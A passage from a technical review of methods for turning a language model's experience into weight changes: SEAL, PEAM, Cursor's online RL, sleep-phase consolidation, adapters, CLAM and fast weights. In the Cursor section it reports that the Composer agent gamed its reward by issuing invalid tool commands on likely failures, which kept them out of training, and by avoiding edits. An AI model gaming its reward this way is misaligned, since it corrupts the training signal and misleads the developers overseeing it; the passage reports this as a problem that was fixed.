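The outer loop uses these rewards to change how the model writes self-edits. Each reward comes from a complete training run followed by a test, so the program can't work backwards through that process to find which changes to *θ* would raise the reward. The researchers found standard reinforcement-learning algorithms unstable and used a filter instead. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program trained and tested three copies of the model for every self-edit, averaged their scores, and selected the best self-edit for each passage. It then fine-tuned the original model to write those 50 self-edits when given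 their passages. The trained copies were used only for scoring, and the model carried its improved way of writing training data into the next round.

After two rounds, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on 974 questions about 200 new passages. They trained either a separate copy of the model on each passage or one copy on all 200 together. The figures are the percentages of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

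| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which supports Dennis and colleagues' reliance on paraphrases. SEAL also did slightly better than training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, though GPT-4.1 had not been similarly trained to write useful training data. GPT-4.1 graded the answers in every condition.

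Changing the prompt could achieve much of SEAL's gain. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite a passage in several ways instead of listing implications, its accuracy on single passages was 49.4 per cent, already above SEAL's 47.0. Two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 55.6. Across the five prompts they tried, two rounds added 2.5 to 11.4 points. Asking for questions and answers gave the lowest accuracy before the outer loop, 37.3 per cent, so the question-and-answer format alone is unlikely to explain Dennis and colleagues' high scores.

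In a second experiment, the self-edit was a set of training instructions. The tasks were coloured-grid puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. A small Llama model chose how to generate variations of the examples, such as rotated grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes. The share of its self-edits that led to a correct solution rose from 20 per cent before the outer loop to 72.5 per cent after it. The test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings known from earlier work.

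SEAL takes a lot of compute because each reward requires a training run. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 runs took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. SQuAD includes them, but an agent's logs usually don't. The SEAL paper suggests that the model could write its own questions while the text is still in its context.

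Repeated self-edits caused forgetting. As SEAL updated one model on a series of passages, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed. SEAL's reward doesn't penalise forgetting, so the outer loop doesn't select for self-edits that preserve older knowledge.

The model also worked within narrow limits, because people chose the passages, the form of the request, the training method and the reward, and their program started every update. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a newer model, Qwen3-8B, write the request for training data and choose key training settings. Its best score on SQuAD was 45.1 per cent, against 50.3 per cent with the researchers' rewriting request. Qwen3-8B soon began repeating much the same strategies. Showing it a record of its best and worst earlier attempts raised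 the scores, but could also make its proposals converge faster.

### PEAM: learning from failures in Minecraft

*PEAM* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own results to determine when to train. The agent plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, by writing short programs that control a character. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, explores and writes new programs. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, handles the skills that training has moved into its adapters. If its program fails, GPT-4o takes over.

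The system stores successful attempts, and pairs in which one attempt failed and a later one succeeded in very similar circumstances. Training teaches the smaller model to imitate the successes and to prefer the corrected program to the failed one. Roughly 40 per cent of the about 80 recorded failures gave a usable pair. An update runs when a skill's recent failure rate is significantly above its earlier rate and the skill scores well for usefulness, reliability and novelty. The researchers wrote this rule in advance, and updates don't need individual approval.

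On 11 tasks with three attempts each, PEAM succeeded in 23 of 33 attempts, and VOYAGER, an earlier agent that stores its skills as code, succeeded in 18. Guo and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.018 for this difference, but the exact two-sided form of the test they name can't give a value below about 0.06 for a difference of five successes in paired attempts. PEAM used about 4,600 tokens per task and VOYAGER used about 31,200, because PEAM didn't have to put its skills back into the context each time.

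PEAM has separate adapters for crafting, gathering and combat, so training one leaves the others unchanged. Its crafting skills did not measurably decline after later training on gathering and combat, whereas a single shared adapter lost 32.4 per cent of its earlier performance. These results don't show whether learning a new crafting skill would damage an older one in the same adapter.

### Retraining on live usage at Cursor

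Cursor, which makes a code editor, already uses retraining on experience in a product. Its Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company turns users' responses into training data.

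A simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor's training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Calculating each adjustment requires users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users before making the next adjustment. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

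Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer, so the model had mainly learned when not to suggest anything.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar process for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13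 per cent.

Cursor selects the data, defines the reward, starts the training and decides whether to release the result. Composer has no formal part in these decisions, but its behaviour can still affect what it learns from. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting examples with invalid commands as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

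Unlike Dennis and colleagues' adapters, these updates pool the reactions of many users into one set of weights. They can teach Composer that developers dislike a certain kind of edit, but they aren't designed to store one customer's database address. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would bring its training closer to consolidating one customer's experience.

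## Sleep phases that move short-term memory into weights

SEAL lost some accuracy on earlier passages as it trained on new ones. One proposed remedy is a sleep phase, a scheduled period in which a model stops serving requests and moves recent information into slower-changing weights before newer information can overwrite it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. A first version appeared on the review site OpenReview in September 2025, and Google Research presented the method to a wider audience in *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026. Turing Post discusses it alongside another paper whose "sleep" phase works on fast weights, internal values that a model rewrites while it runs.

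### Catastrophic forgetting

A toy model with two weights shows how training on new data can erase old abilities. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, both weights are 1, and it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight has no effect on this example, so training raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1. The model now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

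Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both examples. Training didn't find them because nothing in the new data penalized getting the old example wrong. Researchers first observed this effect in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, large language models are still just as prone to it.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the usual remedies into replay, regularisation and dynamic architectures. Replay trains on old examples alongside new ones, which would lead the toy model to 3 and −1. Regularisation limits changes to weights that matter for old knowledge. It would hold *w*₁ near 1, so the model would learn the new example less well. A dynamic architecture adds capacity. A third weight, active only for the new input, could supply the missing 2 without changing the old weights.

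Behrouz and colleagues rely mainly on added capacity, along with replay in which the model trains on text it generates. They attribute forgetting to a model's limited number of parameters. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the toy model had room for both examples and still forgot.

### Memory that changes at several speeds

The sleep method builds on Nested Learning, a way of designing models that Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* presented in November 2025, and on a prototype called Hope. An ordinary language model's only memory is its constantly changing context and its fixed weights. Hope adds blocks of weights that update at various rates between these two extremes. According to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, the fast blocks process live input while the slower ones distil what is worth keeping.

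A block with an update period of *C* steps changes only when the step number *i* is a multiple of *C*. Its new weights are then

*θ*ₙₑw = *θ* − Σ *η*ₜ*g*ₜ,

where the sum runs over the steps since the last update, *g*ₜ is the correction calculated from the input at step *t*, and *η*ₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. One diagram in the sleep paper shows three blocks with periods of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

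Suppose a model with these three blocks reads in a manual at step 300 that a pump's filter lasts 400 hours. The model can look back at that sentence while it is in the context. At step 1,000, the fast block updates its weights on everything it has processed so far, including the manual, so the weights now hold some trace of the fact. The block's next update, at step 2,000, could wipe out that trace, so the model sleeps before the update takes effect.

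### One consolidation step

The program calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet. It then sets up two versions of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is the current model, with the pump fact still in its fast block. The student has the new fast-block weights, so it has lost whatever the update will erase, but it also has an extra low-rank expert in the middle block. Experts are parallel sub-networks within a layer, and a component called a router selects which of them process each input. The new expert is low-rank, meaning it consists of two thin matrices, like a LoRA adapter.

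Training changes only the new expert and continues until the student behaves much like the teacher. The expert therefore has to supply what the fast block is about to lose. The program then applies the postponed update and turns on the expert in the running model.

By step 5,000, the middle block has collected several of these experts and is itself due to change. The same procedure distils its contents into one new expert in the slow block. The program then resets the middle block's temporary experts to free their capacity for the next round. Behrouz and colleagues compare this reset to the way the brain prunes unneeded connections between neurons. The risk is that if the slow block's expert failed to learn the figure of 400 hours, the model has no other copy once the manual has left its context.

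Behrouz and colleagues call the transfer knowledge seeding. The teacher is slightly smaller than the student because it lacks the new expert, whereas distillation usually goes from a large model to a smaller one. The procedure otherwise resembles context distillation, but the teacher's extra information is held in fast-changing weights instead of a prompt.

### What the imitation reward measures

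A sleeping model receives no outside data, so the teacher generates the practice text. The student writes text as well, and the program compares the two models' next-word probabilities on it, as in the on-policy methods described earlier. Behrouz and colleagues found that this alone left the student with knowledge it made little use of, so they added a reward for imitating the teacher. Training raises the average value of

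(1 − *α*) × reward − *α* × divergence between teacher and student,

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

To calculate the reward, the program cuts off one of the teacher's texts at a random point and has the student continue it. It then compares the student's continuation with the teacher's:

reward = *γ* × *r*(meaning) + (1 − *γ*) × *r*(wording).

A separate, frozen model sets *r*(meaning) to 1 if the two continuations mean the same and 0 otherwise. For *r*(wording), the program counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one continuation into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer one, and subtracts the result from 1. If the count exceeds a set limit, *r*(wording) is 0.

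Suppose the teacher's continuation about the filter has ten tokens and the student's differs in one, so *r*(wording) is 0.9. With *γ* at 0.5, the reward is 0.95 if the changed token is harmless, but 0.45 if it turns 400 hours into 40.

The reward depends on agreement with the teacher, so a student gets the full reward even for repeating something the model misread while awake. What the teacher writes about also limits the transfer, so if none of its practice texts mention the pump, the filter's lifetime may not reach the weights at all. Search Engine Journal reports that Google presents this selectivity as part of the design, because the model isn't meant to copy every detail of its short-term memory.

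### Dreaming

The second stage, dreaming, also changes the weights, whereas Anthropic's process of the same name edits files. Dreaming adapts SEAL's method of rewarding a model for writing useful training data. The model writes synthetic texts, or dreams, with a text such as the pump manual in its context. Each router activates one randomly chosen expert in addition to its normal choice, so that unrelated knowledge influences the dreams.

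The program then scores each dream using its gradient, which measures how training on that dream would change each weight. It keeps the highest-scoring dreams and adds a few at random for variety. A large gradient shows that a dream would change the model a lot, but not that it would improve the model. The paper also doesn't explain how it reduces a gradient, which has one number for every weight, to a single score.

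SEAL's loop then rewards a dream only if a copy of the model improves after training on it, and the model learns to write more dreams like the rewarded ones. In an experiment with grid puzzles, the model wrote 60 dreams per puzzle, and the program rejected 45 of them.

Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as self-improvement "without human supervision", but the reward requires testing each copy, and people wrote the test questions in the main experiment. To dream usefully about the pump manual, an agent would need questions about it with known answers. SEAL had the same difficulty with agents' logs.

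### Retention of languages, categories and long documents

The tests most relevant to forgetting used consolidation without dreaming. Behrouz and colleagues plot these results and give few exact scores.

In the translation test, a model was given material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from its original training, and translated phrases into English. When the model was given only one language, Hope with consolidation matched or beat ordinary in-context learning. When it was given both in sequence, in-context learning dropped sharply, almost to the level of a model given neither. Hope retained more with each added consolidation stage, and with three stages it came close to its single-language scores. Supervised fine-tuning on the two languages led to forgetting of at least one and did worse than in-context learning on at least one. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's post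 describes the loss under the sleep method as near zero. However, the test used only two languages, a short sequence for a method meant to let a model keep learning throughout its lifetime.

Another test introduced new categories in stages and asked the model to sort text into them. The three datasets cover 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of banking query and 70 kinds of encyclopedia entry. Hope with consolidation was the most accurate on all three, beating both Hope without the distillation step and elastic weight consolidation, a well-known form of regularisation. The comparison with Hope without distillation is more informative, because it suggests that the sleep phase adds something beyond blocks that update at different speeds.

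BABILong tests whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through very long texts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Titans and ARMT, two small models built for long texts, matched Hope up to about a million tokens and then declined steeply, while Hope stayed almost perfect up to ten million. But Hope and the other small models had been trained on tasks like the benchmark's, and the GPT models had not. Without that training, all the small models, including Hope, did much worse. The GPT models are also old by 2026 standards.

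### Mathematics

Behrouz and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on mathematical reasoning using consolidation alone. The table shows the larger model's percentage scores on problems from three competitions, averaged over 16 attempts. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and OPSD is on-policy self-distillation from a teacher that sees a checked solution.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
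|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5 | 66.4 | 43.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| Self-distillation (OPSD) | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| OPSD with added experts | 77.9 | 68.2 | 45.9 |
| Sleep consolidation | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Without added experts | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
| Without the imitation stage | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
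| Without the reward for meaning | 78.9 | 69.2 | 44.5 |

Consolidation scored highest of the main methods on all three, but by small margins. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so consolidation's 2.6-point lead over OPSD on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem. With the smaller model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, its leads over OPSD ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points. The paper concludes that every component helps, though the version without the reward for meaning did slightly better than the full method on AIME 2025.

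The added experts, which are supposed to prevent forgetting, contributed about one point. Mathematics problems may be a poor test of their benefit, because they require reasoning, not recall of anything the model read while awake.

Consolidation took four times as long as supervised fine-tuning for the same number of training steps, but fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as consolidation to reach the same scores.

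### Facts from passages, with and without dreaming

The SQuAD test that Zweiger and colleagues used for SEAL separates the two stages most clearly. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly without the passage in context. SEAL's scores here differ slightly from those in the SEAL paper.

| Training | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 31.9 |
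| Fine-tuning without dreams | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Without gradient selection | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Without random experts | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Consolidation alone raised accuracy by about 4 points over the untrained model. Dreaming added another 13 points for single passages and 10 for the 200 passages together, so most of the improvement came from training on synthetic text. SEAL had already achieved nearly all of that gain without a sleep cycle. The full method beat SEAL by 2.2 points for single passages, or about 21 of the 974 questions, and by 3.0 points for the 200 together.

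Sleep scored 48.9 per cent on single passages, still well below the 55.6 per cent that SEAL reached with a rewriting prompt. Behrouz and colleagues didn't report testing sleep with that prompt.

On the ARC grid puzzles, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80 per cent), compared with 29 of 40 (72.5 per cent) for SEAL. The 40 attempts consisted of five dreams for each of eight puzzles.

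Neither test shows how dreaming affects forgetting. The 200 passages went into a single training run, whereas an agent would sleep after each new batch of experience. Behrouz and colleagues argue that consolidating first protects older knowledge from the changes dreaming makes, but they left dreaming out of their tests of sequential learning.

### In what sense the model modifies itself

The paper's subtitle is *Learning to Self-Modify and Consolidate Memories*. According to Search Engine Journal, Google says in its post that the method operates within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people define. These descriptions are compatible because they concern different parts of the process.

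The paper suggests building the extra experts into the model from the start and masking them until a sleep phase uses them, so "parameter expansion" doesn't change the architecture. The researchers decide how many experts there are and where they go, and they set the update schedule, the training objective, the imitation reward and the test that each dream has to pass. The model supplies the practice text, and in the dreaming stage it learns to write text that improves its own scores. Its outputs therefore help determine its future weights, but it can't change the rules of the training process.

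Search Engine Journal concludes that nothing is modifying itself without supervision, which goes further than Google's statement. People can write a rule in advance and then let it run without reviewing each result. The step count triggers each sleep, and the paper describes no point at which a person approves a new expert before it is used. The method counts as self-modification if the term covers weight changes that result from data the model generated, on a schedule that needs no further human decision, but not if it means that a model redesigns its own training.

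Search Engine Journal notes that Google has announced no plans to deploy the method and that nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The new facts in the experiments came from documents, so there is no evidence yet on whether the method works with user conversations or an agent's own logs.

### How often the core model should change

In a March 2026 position paper, Dorovatas and colleagues propose pairing an external store with rare updates to the core model. They argue that frequent updates cause forgetting, can make training unstable, and gradually reduce a network's ability to learn anything new. The store handles quick adaptation, so the core model doesn't need to change fast. They would update the core model to draw general skills from many stored experiences, and would leave individual facts in the store. They cite earlier work by Behrouz as an example of treating the core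 model as the system's only memory, an approach they consider still prone to forgetting.

Rare updates also make a model easier to check. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, commenting on Nested Learning, said that users trust static weights because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today." Search Engine Journal adds that a false fact is easy to correct until consolidation writes it into the weights, so a longer interval between updates leaves more time to catch it.

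The sleep experiments partly support this view. When Behrouz and colleagues updated Hope's slowest block, its long-term memory, more often, Hope scored lower on questions about patient records and research papers and on a search task with long texts. But scores rose when they added more consolidation stages, and the translation test suggests that a model can learn new material in stages without losing most of what it learned before. Freezing the old weights and training only new ones may therefore reduce the need for long waits between updates.

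That protection depends on a supply of unused experts. Each sleep takes up some capacity. The resets free it in the faster blocks, but the slowest block has nowhere to pass its contents. Behrouz and colleagues report no experiment that continues until the slowest block is full. They also didn't compare sleep with the approach that Dorovatas and colleagues recommend, which combines a well-kept external store with occasional training. There, a compressed version of the stored experience remains after the update, and the model can still consult it if training missed something.

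## Borderline cases between memory and weights

Context distillation and sleep phases train new content into a model's weights, while notes and retrieval don't change the weights. Several techniques fall between these, storing experience as numbers instead of text but keeping those numbers separate from the original weights. The table compares four of them with a fifth technique that edits the original weights without the usual kind of training.

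| Technique | What goes in | What the program computes | What persists | Do the original weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt tokens | Records of past tasks | 20 vectors, by training | The vectors | No |
| One adapter per document | A document and questions about it | An adapter, by training | A collection of adapters | No |
| Generated adapter | Conversations | An adapter, from one pass of a second network | The adapter and a compact internal state | No |
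| Fast weights | Text about to leave the context | New fast-weight values, by a fixed rule | The fast weights, until the program resets them | No |
| Computed edit | An instruction and sample answers | A change to the weight matrices, by least squares | The edited weights | Yes |

### Trained prompt tokens

A model first converts each token of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program can add extra vectors in front of those for the text. These extra vectors correspond to no real word, and training can adjust their numbers while every weight stays fixed. *Self-Consolidation for Self-Evolving Agents* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 such vectors to store lessons from an agent's earlier tasks.

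EvoSC also keeps ordinary notes. The model compares successful attempts with failed ones and writes down likely mistakes and useful patterns. EvoSC trains the vectors by context distillation, in which the teacher has many records of successful tasks in its context, while the student has fewer records plus the vectors. In the largest setting, the teacher saw 20 records and the student saw 8, so the vectors had to supply what the other 12 contributed.

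The clearest gains came on knowledge-graph tasks, in which an agent answers questions by following links between entities. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, EvoSC averaged 37.7 per cent and the best competing method 32.0 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 38.4 and 27.8 per cent. These figures overstate the lead, because EvoSC's averages include a setting with 16 records in which the other methods ran out of memory. Over the three settings that every method completed, EvoSC averaged about 36 per cent with either model.

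On the other two kinds of task, the vectors themselves did little to improve scores. With the Llama model, EvoSC averaged 65.2 per cent on database tasks without the vectors and 65.1 per cent with them. On operating-system tasks, the average rose from 49.5 to 50.1 per cent. The vectors let Qwen2.5-7B draw on 32 records without running out of memory, as it did without them, but its scores with 32 records were no higher than its best with fewer.

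A program can remove the vectors as easily as it can remove a prompt, but nobody can read them as text. A legal definition of weights could plausibly include or exclude them.

### One adapter per document

To store many distilled contexts, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, distil each document into its own adapter, using 1,000 model-written questions about it. If a single adapter absorbs one document after another, later documents overwrite earlier ones.

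The program must then find the right adapter, much as a notes system must find the right note. Suppose it holds adapters for 300 manuals and a user asks how long a pump's filter lasts. The program compares the question with each manual by meaning and picks three candidates. It briefly attaches each candidate's adapter and calculates the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer. A small network then chooses one adapter using the similarity scores, some of the model's internal values and the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The original model processes the question only once, so trying another adapter takes little extra computation.

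The table shows how two Qwen2.5 models scored on questions about story summaries (NarrativeQA) and short passages (SQuAD). NarrativeQA answers are scored by overlap with reference answers, and SQuAD answers by F1, another measure of overlap.

| | Stories, 0.5B | Stories, 7B | Passages, 0.5B | Passages, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document or adapter | 12.3 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 22.0 |
| One adapter for all documents, best method | 9.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
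| Separate adapters, chosen from three candidates | 23.6 | 27.7 | 43.1 | 46.6 |
| Separate adapters, correct one supplied | 30.2 | 36.8 | 50.1 | 57.0 |
| Three retrieved documents in context | 20.2 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 72.2 |

Separate adapters largely avoid the overwriting. With the larger model, however, retrieving the text worked much better than using adapters, even when the program was given the correct adapter. With contexts of 4,000 tokens, the adapter system did need about 415 times fewer arithmetic operations per query than reading three retrieved documents. But adapters take up a lot of storage. An adapter of this kind for the 7B model holds roughly 160 million numbers, while the average SQuAD passage had 159 tokens.

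An adapter can also make the model worse at answering questions unrelated to its document. When the program always attached an adapter, the 7B model's accuracy on general common-sense questions fell from 85.2 to 72.4 per cent. Zheng and colleagues added a check that removes the adapter if the entropy of the first token is high, which raised accuracy to 79.4 per cent.

### CLAM: an adapter from a single pass

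Training an adapter takes many rounds of adjustment. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) replaces them with one calculation by a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The system is called CLAM (Carried Latent Adapter Memory).

The frozen base model first reads a session, and the hypernetwork compresses the base model's internal values into a fixed number of slots. It combines these with the slots carried over from earlier sessions:

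new slot = (1 − *g*) × old slot + *g* × contribution of the new session,

and then rescales the result. The hypernetwork calculates a separate *g*, between 0 and 1, for each slot. A slot with *g* at 0.1 keeps most of its old content, while one with *g* at 0.9 loses most of it. After the last session, the hypernetwork converts the slots into a rank-8 adapter for one matrix in every layer. The adapter has the same size however many sessions came before. For Qwen3-4B it holds about 3.5 million numbers and takes up 7 megabytes.

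The slow learning happens beforehand, when the hypernetwork is trained. Suri and Manocha trained it by context distillation on synthetic conversation histories drawn from a collection of about 900,000. Each base model needs its own hypernetwork. A user's later conversation doesn't change the stored weights of the hypernetwork or the base model. But to answer a question, the program adds the adapter to a working copy of the base weights, so the model runs on altered weights.

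CLAM also keeps the conversations as text and retrieves five relevant pieces for each question. The researchers tested both parts on LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, two benchmarks for remembering long conversations. The figures are the percentages of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Benchmark and base model | Adapter only | Retrieved text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Gemma-2-2B | 21.9 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
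| LoCoMo, Qwen3-4B | 22.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 |
| LoCoMo, Mistral-7B | 23.8 | 47.7 | 55.3 |
| LongMemEval-S, Gemma-2-2B | 15.6 | 35.3 | 39.3 |
| LongMemEval-S, Qwen3-4B | 15.0 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| LongMemEval-S, Mistral-7B | 15.6 | 46.8 | 53.2 |

The adapter carries some content, since the base models scored only 1 to 4 per cent on a subset of LoCoMo without any memory, but it is a poor substitute for the text. It helped most on the LoCoMo questions where retrieval had missed the evidence, adding 12 to 15 points. On LongMemEval-S, which had only 173 usable questions, the 95 per cent intervals for all three gains over retrieval alone reached zero.

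Twenty-nine of those questions concerned facts that had changed during the conversations, like the switch from Polars back to pandas. With the adapter added to the retrieved text, Gemma answered three fewer of them correctly, Qwen two fewer, and Mistral two more. These numbers are too small to show whether the adapter preserves outdated facts, but there is no sign that it helps with updates.

CLAM's clearest advantage is speed. With Qwen3-4B, it built its memory of a LoCoMo conversation in about 10 seconds, compared with 201 seconds for Mem0, which uses a language model to extract notes. The two were similarly accurate with Qwen, but CLAM scored 6 to 20 points higher with the other two models.

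### Fast weights and a cleared cache

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz and colleagues train new experts during a sleep phase. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use the same word for a process that involves no training while the model is in use. Their models combine two kinds of memory. A cache holds separate entries for every recent token, and a matrix of fast weights, *S*, compresses older material into a fixed size. For each token, the model calculates a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*. In its simplest form, the rule is

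*S*ₙₑw = *αS* + *βvk*ᵀ, output = *S*ₙₑw*q*,

where *α* controls how much old content remains and *β* how strongly the model writes the new item. Suppose *S* starts at zero, *β* is 1, *k* is (1, 0) and *v* is (3, 5). The new matrix is [3 0; 5 0], with a semicolon between its rows. A later query of (1, 0) returns (3, 5), even if the original token has left the cache. The ordinary weights determine the keys, values and queries, and they don't change.

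When the context is full, the model processes it *N* times, updating *S* on each pass, and then the program clears the cache. Ordinary models of this type make one pass. The extra passes give the model time to work something out from the text before losing access to it.

One test used Rule 110, a rule for updating a row of zeros and ones. The model read four rows of 24 digits, with the cache cleared after each, and then had to give the first digit each row would have after applying the rule 32 times. A model that made one pass got all four right about 10 per cent of the time. Two passes raised this to about 20 per cent, and three or four to over 30 per cent. The rows were the same length in every condition, so the improvement came from extra computation, not more storage.

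Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models on long arithmetic word problems. On problems with six operations, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro's score rose from 41.9 per cent with one pass to 61.5 per cent with four. The 2-billion-parameter Jet-Nemotron's score rose from 74.2 per cent to 81.2 per cent with six passes. The question came before the rest of the problem, so it could guide what the models consolidated. An agent usually has to store its work before it sees the questions it will later need to answer.

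The training procedure also resets *S* to zero at the start of each problem. These experiments therefore show memory that outlasts the cache, but not memory that persists between sessions, which would require a program to save *S* and reload it.

### How a context acts like a change of weights

A change of weights could reproduce the effect of even an ordinary prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the context, and a feedforward part, which first multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*.

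Let *a* be the feedforward part's input for a certain token without the context, and *a*′ its input with the context. The context changes the result of the multiplication from *Wa* to *Wa*′. Removing the context and adding the following matrix to *W* has the same effect:

*ΔW* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / |*a*|².

Because *a*ᵀ*a* equals |*a*|², multiplying *ΔW* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*), the difference that the context made. *ΔW* has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that does this.

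Take *W* as the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, with *a* = (1, 0) and *a*′ = (1, 2). The difference *a*′ − *a* is (0, 2), and |*a*|² is 1, so

*ΔW* = [0 0; 2 0] and *W* + *ΔW* = [1 0; 2 1].

Multiplying the new matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), the same result as with the context.

Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations agreed to within about one millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the original result to every position in the text, to later layers and to layers with normalisation, and tested it on simple regression.

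Despite the equivalence, a model reading a prompt never calculates *ΔW*, and its stored weights stay the same. Dherin and colleagues also show that the successive changes implied as a model reads more tokens can be written as gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary training, but they acknowledge that any series of added changes can be written this way. Their regression experiments are better evidence of a similarity to training, because the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning on the same examples.

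### Why one fixed edit is only an approximation

Both *a* and *a*′ depend on the token that the model is processing, so each token needs its own *ΔW*. Suppose a second token has the input (2, 0) without the context and (2, 2) with it. The context again adds (0, 2), but |*a*|² is now 4, so the formula gives [0 0; 1 0], with a 1 in the lower left corner instead of the first token's 2. If the program used the first token's edit for both, the second result would be (2, 4) instead of (2, 2).

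A single edit can't match the context's effect on both tokens exactly. With *m* in the lower left corner, the errors for the two tokens are *m* − 2 and 2*m* − 2. The sum of their squares is smallest when *m* is 1.2, which gives (1, 1.2) and (2, 2.4), neither of which is an exact match.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of compromise to a real language model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters. The method runs the model on sample answers with and without an instruction and records the differences at each layer. The average difference becomes a fixed vector that the layer adds, and least squares gives a fixed change to the layer's weight matrix. The method applies these changes in small steps over several batches. It uses no gradient training, so a rule limited to "training" might not cover it, but the edited weights last as long as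 fine-tuned weights.

| Task | Original model with the instruction | Edited model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translating Spanish words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Translating French words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Recalling 8 invented word pairs | 100 | 99 |
| Recalling 32 invented word pairs | 100 | 91 |

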